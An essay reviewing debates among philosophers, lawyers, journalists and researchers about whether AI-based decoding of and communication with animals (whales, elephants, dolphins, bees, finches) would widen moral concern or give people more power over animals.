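# Would talking to animals help or harm them? The debate among philosophers and journalists

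## What AI can do with animal signals, and how the ethical argument began

Since about 2017, several research groups have used machine learning to search recordings of whales, birds, elephants and bats for meaning. The Earth Species Project, a non-profit, studies species across the animal kingdom. Project CETI, the Cetacean Translation Initiative, concentrates on sperm whales, and Google has built a model for dolphins. Some of the people doing this work expect machines to exchange signals with animals before 2030. Philosophers, lawyers, journalists and the researchers disagree about whether that would be good for the animals. Some hope that people will treat animals better once they understand them, while others worry that people who can speak to animals could also deceive them, lure them or put them to work.

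### Recording, playback and two-way communication

Headlines about "talking to animals" treat three activities as one, though they require very different things of the technology and of the animal. The elephant call for bees illustrates the differences. Elephants are terrified of honeybees, which can get into their trunks and ears and sting them, and they have a particular call for them. Karen Bakker, a professor at the University of British Columbia and the author of *The Sounds of Life*, used the call as an example in a conversation on Vox's podcast *Unexplainable* (2023).

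Recording and sorting animal sounds is the oldest part of the work and the part that AI has changed most. Biologists can record elephants without the animals noticing. They note what is happening at the time and look for sounds that go with particular events. Field recordings usually contain background noise and several animals calling at once. Vox's *How AI could help us talk to animals*, a video by the producer Laura Bult, explains one way to separate the calls. Engineers trained a model on music until it could separate voice from instruments in songs new to it, and researchers have since had some success using similar algorithms to isolate one macaque's call from a group. Other software groups the calls by type, producing a catalogue in which one entry might be "this rumble, when bees are near".

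Playback means playing a recorded or synthetic animal sound to animals and watching how they respond. The catalogue entry is only a correlation, since an elephant might make the same rumble whenever it is upset. To test it, researchers play the call when there are no bees about. If the call works as a bee alarm, elephants that hear it should behave as if bees were coming, and Bakker reported that they do, gathering together and dusting themselves. Pilcher (2026) points out in *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* that biologists ran such experiments for decades before AI. AI adds the ability to generate new calls. The experiment requires giving the elephants a false alarm, so it affects them in a way that recording them does not.

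In two-way communication, a person or machine sends signals to an animal and answers its replies. With the bee call, a loudspeaker would play the alarm, software would detect any calls the elephants made in reply, and the loudspeaker would respond to those. Bakker told Dhanesha in a Vox interview (2022) that rudimentary versions already existed for honeybees and dolphins, and to some extent for elephants. The example in the interview is closer to giving orders than to conversation. A German team had put a robot in a beehive, and it could signal the bees to stop moving or direct them to a source of nectar.

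Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Earth Species Project, said on *Unexplainable* that the three activities need not come in order, and that conversation could begin before researchers have finished decoding, that is, working out what an animal's signals mean to members of its own species. Someone who speaks no Chinese can build a chatbot that does, because the model only has to learn which patterns follow which. In the same way, a machine could produce plausible whale or finch replies that nobody, including its makers, understood, and much of the later ethical worry goes back to this possibility. Raskin said his group would soon start real-time experiments of this kind with captive zebra finches, and that animal-to-AI exchange would be possible "certainly before 2030".

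### Translation by shape

Raskin's hope for actual decoding rests on an advance in machine translation in 2017, the year the Earth Species Project began. A language model can represent each word as a point in a space of many dimensions, placed according to the company the word keeps. Words with similar meanings end up close together, and pairs of words with the same relationship end up the same distance apart in the same direction. King is to man as queen is to woman, so that

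$$v(\text{king}) - v(\text{man}) + v(\text{woman}) \approx v(\text{queen})$$

where $v$ stands for a word's position. Add the same step, king minus man, to "boy" and the result lies near "prince". The computer has no idea what a king is. It has only the relations, and the whole set of relations gives the language a shape.

In 2017 researchers found that the shapes of different human languages are similar enough to lay over each other. In the simplest version, they look for a single rotation $W$ that turns the English cloud of points onto the Portuguese one, so that $W\,v(\text{dog})$ lands on or near the Portuguese word for dog. A rotation keeps all the distances inside the cloud the same, so a match reflects a similarity between the languages and isn't just the result of distorting one to fit the other. The method needs no dictionary, and Raskin said it works for Finnish, Urdu, Aramaic and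 Esperanto as well as for close relatives like English and Spanish.

The proposal is to build such a cloud out of animal calls and see where it overlaps with the one for human language. If the elephants' bee call related to their other calls roughly as "bee" relates to "sting", "danger" and "run", it would land near the English word, and a translator could work out its meaning without ever having watched an elephant meet a bee. Where the clouds didn't overlap, Raskin expected at least to see that something complex was there. By 2023 he was calling the rotation method "Stone Age", one tool among many, but he was still betting that animal calls and human language share some structure.

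Bakker doubted the bet. An elephant has its own umwelt, the world as a given species senses and experiences it, and nobody has shown that an elephant's resembles a human's, so its cloud might share very few concepts with ours. Bakker also suggested that a species could have different "languages" for different seasons, as Indian classical music has morning and evening ragas, or that a migrating whale could use one in the Bering Strait and another in the warm water where it gives birth.

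Raskin granted that a sperm whale, which by Raskin's account spends 80% of its life in darkness a kilometre down, might live in a completely different world, but gave two reasons to expect some overlap with human experience. Some species pass the mirror test, in which an animal notices a painted spot on its reflection and tries to get it off its own body, which suggests that it has an image of itself. Several also seem to seek out altered states. Dolphins pass a puffer fish around for its venom, and gorillas and chimpanzees spin on vines until they are dizzy. Both reasons concern what animals may experience, so they are weak evidence about what animals signal to one another, which is what a translation has to work with.

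Bakker predicted that translation would be incomplete. People would be able to detect names, alarm calls and labels for features of the environment, but most of the rest would need new kinds of science. The bee call clearly belongs on that list, and so, it seems, does any other signal that produces a response an observer can predict. Researchers can play a name and see which animal turns, or play an alarm call and see which animals run. Playback is a much weaker test for signals without a predictable response, so it is unclear whether anyone could trust a translated sentence.

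### What researchers had achieved by late 2026

The firmest results fit Bakker's forecast rather well. Joyce Poole, who has studied African elephants for about fifty years, noticed in the 1980s that when an elephant called to her family, sometimes one animal answered and the others ignored her. Decades later Mickey Pardo recorded calls in the field, noting who called, to whom and in what circumstances, and gave nearly 500 of them to a statistical model. From the sound of a new call the model could predict the addressee much better than chance, according to the Vox video. That is evidence for something like names. (Bakker warned that scientists avoid the word and say "individual vocal label", just as most say "communication" and not "language", to keep clear of anthropomorphism: reading human thoughts or feelings into an animal without sufficient evidence.)

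Dolphins have signature whistles, which work much like names. Laela Sayigh's team in Florida has logged more than 250 of them. About half the whistles of free-swimming dolphins were not signature whistles, and among these the team found 20 types that several dolphins shared. According to Pilcher, Sayigh then played these whistles to dolphins to find out what they were for, while drones filmed from above.

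Progress with sperm whales has been in understanding the structure of their communication. The whales communicate in codas, short patterned sequences of clicks. In 2024 Project CETI published a paper arguing that recurring patterns in the codas amount to something like a phonetic alphabet, as The Harvard Crimson's *Are Whales Trying to Tell Us Something?* (2024) reported. Pratyusha Sharma, a computer scientist on the project, explained in WHYY's *How AI and machine learning led to ‘mind blowing’ progress* that the elements combine as letters do, whereas each hieroglyph carries its own meaning. But combination alone doesn't show that codas have meaning, since letters mean nothing by themselves and music also has parts that combine. WhAM, an AI model that generates codas, uses an architecture taken from a music generator, and its builders deliberately left meaning out, according to Atmos' *We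 Are One Step Closer to Understanding Whales. What Now?* They hope to make it conversational in the coming years.

Maier (2026) reports in *Listening to the Deep* that about 22 types of whale coda are known, but none of their meanings are. The same piece describes a 2026 paper by Beguš, Leban and Gero that tries to work around having no known meanings to check against. They trained a generative model on raw whale clicks, then probed it to learn which features of the sound it used to make realistic codas. Those features may matter to whales, but that remains a hypothesis until somebody tests it on a whale.

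NatureLM-audio, the Earth Species Project's general model, takes a recording and a typed question, such as which species is calling or what type of call it is, and answers in words. It makes recording and sorting much faster and opens the work to people who cannot program. Its answers are labels that biologists devised, not translations of a bird's call into a sentence. Google's DolphinGemma, announced in 2025, learned from some forty years of dolphin recordings to predict which sound is likely to come next. This is the skill Raskin described, speaking before understanding, although the press billed the model as a translator. The plan for real exchanges with dolphins relies instead on a few artificial whistles for objects such as seagrass and scarves. The Substack commentary *Talking to Animals* called this a pidgin, far more limited than real dolphin communication, though both sides would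 at least know what they were talking about.

In September 2026, Yossi Yovel of Tel Aviv University and colleagues tested how far sorting sounds can go towards revealing their meaning. They used recordings of human toddlers, whose meanings they could partly check. The toddlers could not yet really talk and were in distress, calling for a parent or asking for food. The researchers had a standard acoustic method and two neural networks group the sounds, with one network trained on animal calls and the other on adult speech. The networks did better than the standard method. But as Xinhua's *AI can recognize animal sound patterns but may miss their meaning* (2026) reported, they sometimes grouped different messages together and separated sounds that carried the same one. They also missed the rising urgency in a run of cries.

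The sample was small, and according to Hayadan's *Hey bat, what did you just say?* (2026, in Hebrew), the result does not show that decoding is impossible. The team tested a step that Raskin's overlay of whole languages needs first, deciding which sounds count as the same "word", but did not test the overlay itself. If that step fails for human infants, where human listeners can correct it, there is little reason to trust it unaided for bats. Yovel's group recommends adding observation of behaviour, playback and sometimes measurements of brain activity.

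Field biologists made similar complaints that month in a Guardian report, which bdnews24's *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* (2026) summarised. Stephanie King, who co-leads a long-running dolphin study in Shark Bay, objected to the words "cracking" and "decoding" and said that asking whether humans might speak dolphin does "the animals a disservice". Decades of research have revealed little about what dolphin sounds mean, partly because dolphins don't process sound as people do. Luke Rendell of the University of St Andrews said the hype had gone beyond the science and that earlier overreach had damaged the field's credibility. Poole called the goal of talking to animals "kind of gimmicky" and said that understanding how elephants communicate was enough.

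Poole helped to find the elephant names with a statistical model, so she is hardly hostile to computers. Raskin says that all his group's work builds on decades of fieldwork. The two camps disagree less about method than about what it will lead to and how soon. On the evidence of late 2026, the sceptics are right about the present. AI has made it much easier to find patterns and has helped to identify some name-like calls, but no one has translated a sperm whale coda or held a conversation with a wild animal in its own signals.

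### How the argument reached the press

The ethical question came up early, in Neel Dhanesha's interview with Bakker, which Vox published on 30 October 2022. Bakker said that the ability to speak to other species could create either a deeper sense of kinship or "a sense of dominion". Bakker and Raskin discussed the subject again at the Aspen Ideas festival, which Axios' *How AI may help humans "talk" to animals* covered on 1 July 2023, and *Unexplainable* released their conversation on 16 August. By then they disagreed in public about whether to halt some of the research. Laura Bult's video for Vox focused more on the science and ended with the hope that discoveries along the way would help people appreciate and protect other species.

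Press coverage grew in 2025, after DolphinGemma. The Jeremy Coller Foundation had promised $10m to whoever deciphered animal communication. A Guardian essay, *We're close to translating animal languages* (2025), reported that Project CETI hoped to speak "Whaleish" as soon as 2026. In September, Nature ran a news feature, Fieldhouse's *AI is helping to decode animals' speech* (2025). By May 2026, Raskin was describing a future in which birds vote and dolphins represent themselves in court, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Animals are Talking to Each Other. Can AI Help Us Understand Them?* (2026).

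Press reports differ on how close translation is. On 9 November 2026, Euronews' *Can AI help us talk to animals?* (2026) called it "a distant prospect". Thirteen days later, Pilcher's article in BBC Science Focus told readers they were on the cusp of meaningful conversation with animals. A 2025 version of that article had the headline *Scientists have almost cracked the secret language of animals*, while the 2026 version described scientists as "now close to cracking" it.

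This coverage contains three disputes, only some of which depend on the technology working as advertised. The first is whether understanding animals would increase moral concern for them, meaning the weight people give to a being's interests for its own sake. The second is how much new power over animals the same tools would give hunters, traders, farmers and armies, and whether rules could limit that power. The third is whether an animal can in any sense consent to being recorded, or to hearing a voice from a loudspeaker that it mistakes for one of its own kind.

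## The case that understanding animals would widen moral concern

### The humpback album

People who expect good things from this research often cite *Songs of the Humpback Whale*, an album that the biologists Roger and Katy Payne released in 1970. Frank Watlington, a US Navy engineer, had recorded hours of eerie sounds in the sea off Bermuda and given the Paynes the tapes, asking them to "go save the whales". Roger Payne and Scott McVay showed in the journal *Science* that humpbacks repeat long, structured sequences, which they called songs. The album became the soundtrack of the "Save the Whales" movement. The US Congress passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act in 1972, and the International Whaling Commission agreed a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982.

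In *What if We Understood What Animals Are Saying?*, Rodríguez-Garavito, Gruber and colleagues (2025) tell this history and suggest that decoding animal communication could change public feeling, and then the law, in the same way. Raskin hopes for a similar shift. In *AI Could Help Us Talk to Animals—but Should It?*, Warner quotes Katie Zacarian, another co-founder of the Earth Species Project, who says that in stories about deforestation or trafficking the animal is "never the narrator or the reporter". Zacarian thinks that could soon change, and that people might then stop seeing themselves as the centre of the universe.

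The dates also fit other explanations. The Whaling Commission had banned humpback hunting by 1966, four years before the record came out, because whalers had killed so many. By 1982 other species were scarce as well, and the commission had gained many members with no whaling industry to protect. The album probably helped, since something had to make people who had never seen a whale care about them, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other causes.

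The album is also odd evidence for the value of decoding. Nobody in 1970 knew what the songs meant, and people were moved by their sound, so the album shows at most that hearing animals can change feelings. A translation might even weaken the effect, since the album would probably have sold fewer copies if the sleeve had explained that a song merely announced the whale's presence and size.

The change of heart was also selective. Most countries gave up whaling when few of their citizens still depended on it, but they kept killing whales accidentally through shipping and fishing, on which nearly everyone depends. Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues cite estimates that ships strike and kill 20,000 whales a year and that fishing gear kills at least 300,000 whales, dolphins and porpoises.

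### Language as a legal argument

César Rodríguez-Garavito, a law professor at New York University, thinks evidence of language could win animals the concern that evidence of their suffering has not. The law separates humans from animals by criteria such as sentience (the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad), intelligence and consciousness, which Rodríguez-Garavito told Warner tend to "slip through your fingers". He thinks evidence of language would be harder to dismiss and would make animals seem more like us. A longer version of the argument appeared in *Ecology Law Quarterly* in October 2025. Its four authors include David Gruber, who founded Project CETI, and Gašper Beguš, who leads the project's linguistics work. The four chose to write about the opportunities and leave the risks to others.

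Their main precedent is the great apes. The philosophers Peter Singer and Paola Cavalieri started the Great Ape Project in 1993 to win basic rights for apes, basing their case on research into apes' tool use, self-awareness and social learning. New Zealand and the European Union have since banned nearly all experiments on great apes, and the US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting biomedical research on chimpanzees in 2015. In 2016 an Argentinian court declared a zoo chimpanzee called Cecilia a legal person, citing what scientists had learned about chimpanzees' minds.

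The record is more mixed than that list suggests. By Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues' own count, seven of the ten personhood cases that followed Cecilia's failed. Voters in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt rejected a proposal to give primates rights to life and to bodily and mental integrity. The American decision on chimpanzees came after an expert committee had found in 2011 that most of the research was unnecessary, so protecting them meant giving up little of value. Britain also offers a counterexample to the claim that suffering doesn't move legislators. It extended its law on animal sentience to octopuses, crabs and lobsters after a review of more than 300 studies of whether they can feel, although nobody had suggested that these animals could talk.

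#### Whales and ship noise

In the more practical half of the argument, decoded distress serves as evidence, and ship noise is the example. Whales depend on sound to find food, mates and one another. The marine scientist Christopher Clark estimated that right whales in Cape Cod Bay lose 50 to 70 per cent of their opportunities to communicate because of routine ship traffic. A 2024 study of the larynx in humpbacks and other baleen whales found that their songs are confined to a frequency range that overlaps with ship noise, so not all whales can avoid the noise by changing pitch.

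Two American statutes could apply, the Marine Mammal Protection Act and the Endangered Species Act. Both forbid anyone to "take" a protected animal without permission, and taking includes harassment as well as killing. Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act, harassment includes acts that could disturb a marine mammal by disrupting behaviour such as migration, nursing, breeding or feeding. The National Marine Fisheries Service, which administers both laws for whales, generally sets the harassment threshold for continuous noise at 120 decibels, and a large tanker can produce about 190.

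The law's wording therefore seems to cover ship noise, but in practice neither statute regulates noise from commercial ships. The permit process starts only when someone applies for permission to disturb whales, and officials told the authors that they had generally received no such applications for vessel noise in two decades.

Only one lawsuit had tested chronic vessel noise under the two acts. In *Cook Inletkeeper v. Raimondo* (2021), environmental groups challenged permits for Hilcorp, an oil and gas company whose tugs towed a drilling rig through an Alaskan inlet. The inlet had an estimated 279 beluga whales in 2018. Hilcorp predicted in its application that the tugs would disturb 15 belugas, but the Fisheries Service counted none because it assumed the whales were "likely habituated" to existing traffic. Judge Gleason found this arbitrary and capricious and struck down part of the permission.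 Later permits for Hilcorp accounted for the tug noise.

Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues would use translation to challenge the claim that belugas near the tugs had "habituated" to the noise. A lawyer could show that they had not if the belugas kept sending messages that researchers knew to be signs of distress, or stopped exchanging the calls they use while nursing. The same evidence might help prove "irreparable harm", which a court would look for before ordering ships to stop.

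This seems right but incomplete. The belugas' lawyers won without translating anything, relying on decibel readings, the agency's own thresholds and the company's own estimate. Biologists can also measure distress without decoding calls. When ship traffic in Canada's Bay of Fundy fell after 11 September 2001, underwater noise dropped by six decibels, and stress hormone levels in right whales' faeces dropped too. This is about as clear a sign of distress as a whale could give, yet commercial shipping is still unregulated under both acts.

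The main obstacles keep cases from being heard on their merits. The Fisheries Service cannot make a shipowner apply for a permit under the Marine Mammal Protection Act, and the act gives the public no right to sue violators. The Endangered Species Act does let the public sue, but precedent suggests that a court would not order a shipping company to apply for a permit. Decoded calls would strengthen a case that a judge heard on its merits, but they would do little for cases that can't get that far unless they led Congress to change the law, which would depend on public feeling.

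#### Duties and personhood

Another obstacle to legal personhood is the view that animals cannot take on legal duties. New York's highest court gave this as one reason in 2022 when it refused to order the release of Happy, an elephant the Bronx Zoo had kept alone for decades. Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues respond with the example of two sperm whales, Fingers and Mysterio. Mysterio was the main babysitter for Fingers' calf, which died. When Mysterio gave birth about a year later, Fingers became the new calf's main babysitter. If researchers could understand what such whales say to one another, they might learn whether the whales regard such care as an obligation.

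The babysitting is striking, but the court also said that the right to seek release protects humans "because they are humans", and no transcript of a whale could overcome that. The paper concedes that equivalent evidence about elephants might not have saved Happy's case. Human infants have no legal duties either, yet the law counts them as persons, so duties can't have been what settled the matter.

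### What radical translation would prove

Marriah Alcantara, a doctoral candidate at York University in Toronto, and Kristin Andrews, a philosopher of animal minds at the City University of New York, make the bolder claim, in a paper for the journal *Topoi* (2026), that conversation with animals would reveal something about their standing whatever they said. They argue that any successful two-way communication would require "radical translation" of the animals' signals, which entails that the animals are rational beings living in normative communities, or groups with standards for how members should behave. Success would therefore reveal a moral landscape that was there all along. It would also create new responsibilities, and in *Listening to animals*, a talk scheduled for November 2026, Alcantara and Andrews ask researchers to prepare the rest of humanity for these.

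*Does Meaning Evolve?* retells the philosopher W. V. Quine's 1960 example of radical translation, in which an anthropologist meets people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The anthropologist guesses that it means "there is a rabbit", then watches whether later uses of the word coincide with rabbits, and corrects the guess if they don't. The anthropologist builds a translation manual this way, word by word. Playback experiments on alarm calls closely resemble this method.

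To translate a word, the anthropologist has to assume that the speaker is rational. The rabbit is evidence about the word only if the speaker has noticed it, believes it is there and means to say so. If speakers might believe anything and say anything for no reason, no observation could count against any translation. Donald Davidson, who developed Quine's idea, concluded that an interpreter must treat speakers as mostly rational and mostly right about their surroundings. A similar argument holds that meaning requires norms. For "gavagai" to mean rabbit, it must be a mistake to shout it at a tree, and many philosophers think a mistake requires a community with a shared standard.

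The argument's first step, from conversation to translation, fails if any exchange of signals and replies counts as two-way communication. The German robot that gave directions to bees needed no translation manual, and Raskin expects machines to exchange calls with finches before anyone understands the calls. Alcantara and Andrews could reasonably say that such an exchange isn't *successful* communication, but then a fluent exchange with a whale would not by itself show that communication had succeeded.

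It may also be possible to translate animal communication without matching texts. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) examine when a machine could do this in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, with no guarantee that the two sides talk about similar things. Roughly, the machine compares many possible translators and keeps the one whose output is most plausible, since a wrong translator will produce nonsense given enough text. The researchers proved how much data this would take in two simplified models of language and checked the results on synthetic data. They conclude that the approach may be feasible for animals if their communication is complex enough.

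This scheme doesn't require anyone to watch a rabbit, but it still assumes rationality, because "plausible" here means something a sensible speaker might say. The programmers have put that assumption into the model.

That exposes the weak point in the second step. Assuming something in order to translate doesn't make it true. If a researcher translates a vervet monkey's call as "leopard" and the translation works every time, that shows a reliable link between the call and leopards. A smoke alarm has a reliable link with smoke, and people translate its beep correctly without supposing that it is rational or belongs to a community. AI systems are a less trivial case. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), a philosophical work on whether AI systems mean anything by their output, notes that radical translation requires beliefs and desires, rational action or knowledge, depending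 on the version. It adds that something like radical translation may still work for AI systems that have no desires of their own, because those systems serve ours.

If radical translation is defined strictly enough, translating an animal does entail that it is rational and has norms. But researchers would then have to know both things before they could say that they had radically translated it. Their evidence would come from behaviour, such as whether other monkeys punish one that gives false alarms, or from babysitters who repay a favour a year later, and they could gather much of it without a translator.

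### Whether knowledge changes conduct

All three hopes face the same difficulty. People already know a good deal about what animals suffer and often carry on regardless. They can tell without software what a pig is expressing when it screams in a slaughterhouse. Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of whales' suffering has not been enough to protect them, and that proof of language may not be enough either. They quote Singer's remark that animals' interests count "only when they do not clash with human interests". David Farrier suggested in a Guardian essay, republished by Animal Survival International, that what nature has to say may not surprise us.

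The best reply is that people can dismiss a scream as instinct or reflex, but would find it harder to dismiss a sentence that way. On this view, translation would matter even if it told people nothing new, because it would remove a convenient reason for doubt.

Related psychology experiments are discouraging for farmed animals. Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian (2010) gave people either dried beef or dried nuts, then asked about their moral concern for animals. Those who had eaten the beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues found that meat-eaters credited a cow or sheep with less of a mind after reading that it was going to slaughter than after reading that it was going to another field. In a further experiment, people who expected to eat meat within minutes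 played down the animal's mind more than people who expected fruit. People seem to doubt animals' minds partly because doing so makes eating meat easier. If so, removing one doubt may only lead them to find another.

*When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less* (2016), by Jared Piazza and Loughnan, comes closest to testing this hope. They told participants how intelligent an animal was and asked about its moral standing. Intelligence counted in favour of tapirs and an invented alien species, but it counted for less with pigs, which the participants' culture eats. None of these studies involved animal speech, and they measured opinions over minutes, whereas the album's admirers have decades in mind. Still, they suggest that learning about an animal's abilities raises moral concern when people have nothing to give up, and has less effect when they might have to stop eating it. The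 response to whales after 1970 fits the same pattern.

Listeners may also admire an animal for words that the translation software supplied. People watching a subtitled film credit the actor with the lines because they already know that actors can speak, but they would be relying on the software for evidence that a whale can speak at all. If an app rendered a whale's coda as a moving sentence about grief, a sceptic could rightly say that the eloquence came from a language model trained on human writing. Careful researchers could publish their confidence in each phrase, or use only labels such as "alarm" and "contact call", but the translation would then lose much of its emotional force.

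A contributor to *hazo's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that translation might build empathy by showing that animals differ as individuals. But the contributor also thought that industry might commission "translations" that made farmed animals sound content.

#### Whales before chickens

If moral concern depends on language, animals with little language may lose concern, or at least gain none. Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues come close to accepting this when they suggest that proof of language could raise whales' moral status enough for captivity to count as a harm to them, even where the law still allowed it for other animals. The mathematics also favors animals with more language, since Goldwasser and colleagues offer hope only for communication that is complex enough. Their method may not work for a chicken with a small set of calls, however good the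 recordings are, and people kill more than 70 billion chickens a year. The contributor to *hazo's quick takes* added that farmers slaughter meat chickens at a few weeks old, so recordings from farms would misrepresent what a chicken can do.

The lawyers answer that whales are a case study and that success with one species would help the rest. There is some precedent for this, since the Swiss campaigners extended the familiar argument about great apes to all primates. But they appealed to what primates can think and feel. An argument from language seems hard to extend from sperm whales to fish, and anyone who tried would probably end up arguing from suffering again.

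### Giving animals a political voice

Some writers want animals to take part in politics as well as benefit from it. The philosopher Eva Meijer, author of *When Animals Speak: Toward an Interspecies Democracy*, makes this case without waiting for a translator. In an interview with Silvello in *Listening to the world*, Meijer says that many humans think only humans speak, "but other animals do as well". On this view, humans are failing to listen. The legal scholars Andrew Torrance and Bill Tomlinson have proposed a "Magna Carta Cetacea" to set out the rights of whales and dolphins, and a "United Species" body within the United Nations to represent nonhumans. In 2023, Māori and other Pacific leaders asked the UN General Assembly to recognise whales as legal persons.

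Much of this could happen without decoding. Courts in Maine and Illinois can already appoint an advocate for the animal in a cruelty case, much as a court appoints a guardian to speak for a child. The advocate can learn what is good for a dog from vets and behaviour experts. Animals also show what they want by what they do. Emergence Magazine's *Animals in the Room* describes them hesitating, taking advantage of a burst of sunlight or ignoring it, and choosing in ways that depend on individual character. An assembly could find out which of two river crossings the elephants preferred by sending someone to watch them.

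Translation would add most on questions that behaviour can't answer, such as whether a group of whales would put up with more noise now in return for a quieter breeding season. Nothing in the research so far suggests that we can ask whales that. If a machine did produce an answer, the people who built it would have chosen what to ask and which calls to count as a yes. Damianos, in *Ecological Translation*, argues that efforts to translate nature represent animals and rivers but also make new political subjects of them and of the humans involved. If a parliament had a seat for whales, the people who wrote the translation software would therefore partly create the member who held it.

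## The case that it would give people more power over animals

Karen Bakker framed the choice as one between kinship and dominion, and warned that dominion could include the power to domesticate species that are still wild. Her main example was a robot honeybee built in Berlin, which also appears in *How To Speak Honeybee*, an essay adapted from *The Sounds of Life*.

### The robot honeybee

A honeybee that has found food dances on the comb in the dark hive. It walks forward waggling its body, circles back and starts again. The angle between the waggling run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and a longer run means the food is further away. Other bees follow the dancer closely, then fly out.

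In the 2022 Vox interview, Bakker said the robot could command bees to stop moving and to fly to nectar. She expected the next stage, in which researchers would place robots in hives that would accept them from birth, to give people "an unprecedented degree of control".

The robot's builders, Landgraf, Bierbach and colleagues (2018), describe something much more modest in *Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers*, which reports a field experiment from the late summer of 2011. Their bee was a piece of sponge wrapped in plastic, with a vibrating wing and a tube that supplied drops of sugar water. A converted plotter moved it over the comb of a hive of 3,000 to 4,000 bees.

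The team trained bees to feed at two sites, each 200 metres from the hive. They then removed the feeders and had the robot advertise the site where the bees had not fed last, or sometimes a third place that had never had food. Bees tend to return to where they last fed, so a flight to the advertised site would suggest that the robot had redirected them.

Bees followed the robot 80 times, on 8 of the 13 days, and never more than two at once. Only six of the followers wore identifying tags, and the team tracked four of those by radar. One had fed only at the first site. It followed 31 waggling runs that pointed to the second, flew there, then turned round and went to its usual feeder. Another followed 47 runs that pointed to the site that had never held food. It set off in a direction roughly between that site and its old feeder, then drifted towards the feeder. A third knew both feeders and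 switched to the advertised one after following the dance. The fourth showed little interest in the robot and kept flying to the site it knew.

This is decent evidence that a machine passed a direction to a bee, which is remarkable, but it rests on three bees, and the team called the result "anecdotal in numbers". The paper reports no command to stop moving. Bees have their own stop signal, which Bakker's essay describes shortly before the robot, so the two may have been confused in the interview. The essay also covers failures more openly. Bees attacked the early prototypes and dragged them out of the hive, and Landgraf did not know why the later robot's commands only sometimes worked.

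Landgraf's team planned to build the next version of its dancing robot into the comb, where it would smell like the rest of the hive. But even a perfect robot would have only as much influence as a dancing bee, and bees weigh a dance against what they already know. The honeybee is also a strange example of a species that has escaped human control until now, since beekeepers have been moving hives and taking honey for thousands of years.

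### Hunting, poaching and fishing

On *Unexplainable*, Bakker named precision hunting, precision fishing and poaching as more immediate dangers. Hunters can use sound to find an animal without sending a signal, but they have to send one to draw it closer.

Microphones and software that recognises a species can already be used to find animals. Bakker expected these tools to speed up the contest between poachers and gamekeepers, who can both use them. Data from a microphone network that rangers use to locate elephants would be just as useful to anyone who stole it. OpenGlobalRights' *Listening to the more-than-human world* lists this "cyber-poaching" among the dangers. It seems to be the closest misuse, since it requires only finding animals, not decoding their calls. Precision fishing is harder to judge, because fishing fleets already find shoals with sonar.

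People used sound to lure animals long before AI. The /Xam of southern Africa whirl a bullroarer, a flat piece of wood on a string, to make bees swarm and to steer them to hives that people can reach. Hunters today can buy loudspeakers loaded with recorded calls. American federal rules generally forbid these for migratory game birds, but in 1999 the US Fish and Wildlife Service allowed them for snow geese so that hunters would kill more of the birds, which were damaging the Arctic tundra. The European Union has banned the use of tape recorders to catch wild birds since 1979, yet trappers in Cyprus still play birdsong at night to draw migrating songbirds into nets.

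These cases support Bakker, since they show that people will use animals' signals to kill them and that regulators think the method works. They also make AI's contribution look smaller, because a recording of a real goose already works on geese. AI would matter more for species that ignore simple recordings, or if it could imitate a particular animal's mother or calf.

### Tourism, armies and taming

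A lure used to kill an animal has to work only once, but luring the same animals back every day is harder because animals often learn to ignore a signal when nothing follows it. Honeyguides, African birds that lead people to bees' nests, keep responding to human callers, presumably because they benefit. Yao hunters in Mozambique take the honey and leave wax for the bird. When these hunters make a special trill and grunt, the chance that a bird will guide them rises from 33% to 66%, and the chance of finding a nest from 17% to 54%.

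Tour operators might try to call whales to their boats, and Mongabay's *Scientists call for ethics rules as AI fuels animal communication research* (2026) lists tourism and military programmes among the possible misusers. Some evidence suggests that a whale would come. *Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence* (2023), by Brenda McCowan and colleagues, describes how researchers played a recorded humpback call from a boat in Alaska. A whale called Twain approached, circled the boat and answered for about twenty minutes. The exchange consisted of a single repeated call, and the researchers judged that Twain had gone from engaged to agitated before leaving. One encounter doesn't show that the method would work reliably, but a tour company might well try it.

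As an example of military use, Bakker cites the Stealthy Insect Sensor Project in the United States, which trains bees to stick out their tongues when they smell dangerous chemicals. Handlers load the bees into cartridges in a monitor that a soldier carries. The bees die inside within a few weeks, and the soldier replaces the cartridge. This grim example shows what an army is willing to do to bees, but the project uses ordinary training rather than the bees' own signals, so it is little evidence of whether decoding those signals would let an army do more.

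Playing calls through a loudspeaker can't domesticate animals, because domestication means breeding them over generations until they differ from their wild relatives. Taming doesn't require knowing their calls either. People in Asia have worked elephants for thousands of years without domesticating them or having a dictionary of their calls. Better signals could plausibly give people a cheap way to control animals from a distance. A farmer might play the call elephants use to warn of bees to keep them out of a maize field, and a developer might play it to drive them off land the elephants need. The elephants would lose something in both cases, but only the farmer's use seems easy to defend, and only if they could feed elsewhere.

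### Speaking before understanding

On the podcast, Aza Raskin warned about people who mean no harm. Raskin compared sending animals convincing calls that nobody understands to approaching speakers of an unknown language and babbling their own patterns back at them. They might reply, but the babbler wouldn't know what either side had said.

Researchers still have a good reason to try live exchanges with animals. Raskin expected such exchanges to make decoding much faster, presumably because a researcher could vary a call and see how the reply changed. But researchers would be sending signals to find out what they do, so nobody can be sure beforehand that the signals are harmless.

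Exchanges of the kind Raskin announced have since taken place with zebra finches. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy listed Logan James and colleagues' *AI-powered playbacks engage in flexible vocal interactions with zebra finches* with its 2026 podcast on the subject. Researchers' understanding of finch calls may be catching up with their ability to exchange them. Julie Elie of the University of California, Berkeley, has helped to identify about 11 types of call, including calls for hunger and danger. Greenwood (2026) reported in *AI could help humans "talk" to birds* that finches in Elie's experiments mixed up calls with similar meanings more often than calls that merely sounded alike. People using a machine restricted to those calls would have at least a rough idea of what it was saying to the birds, but nobody has a comparable understanding of whale calls.

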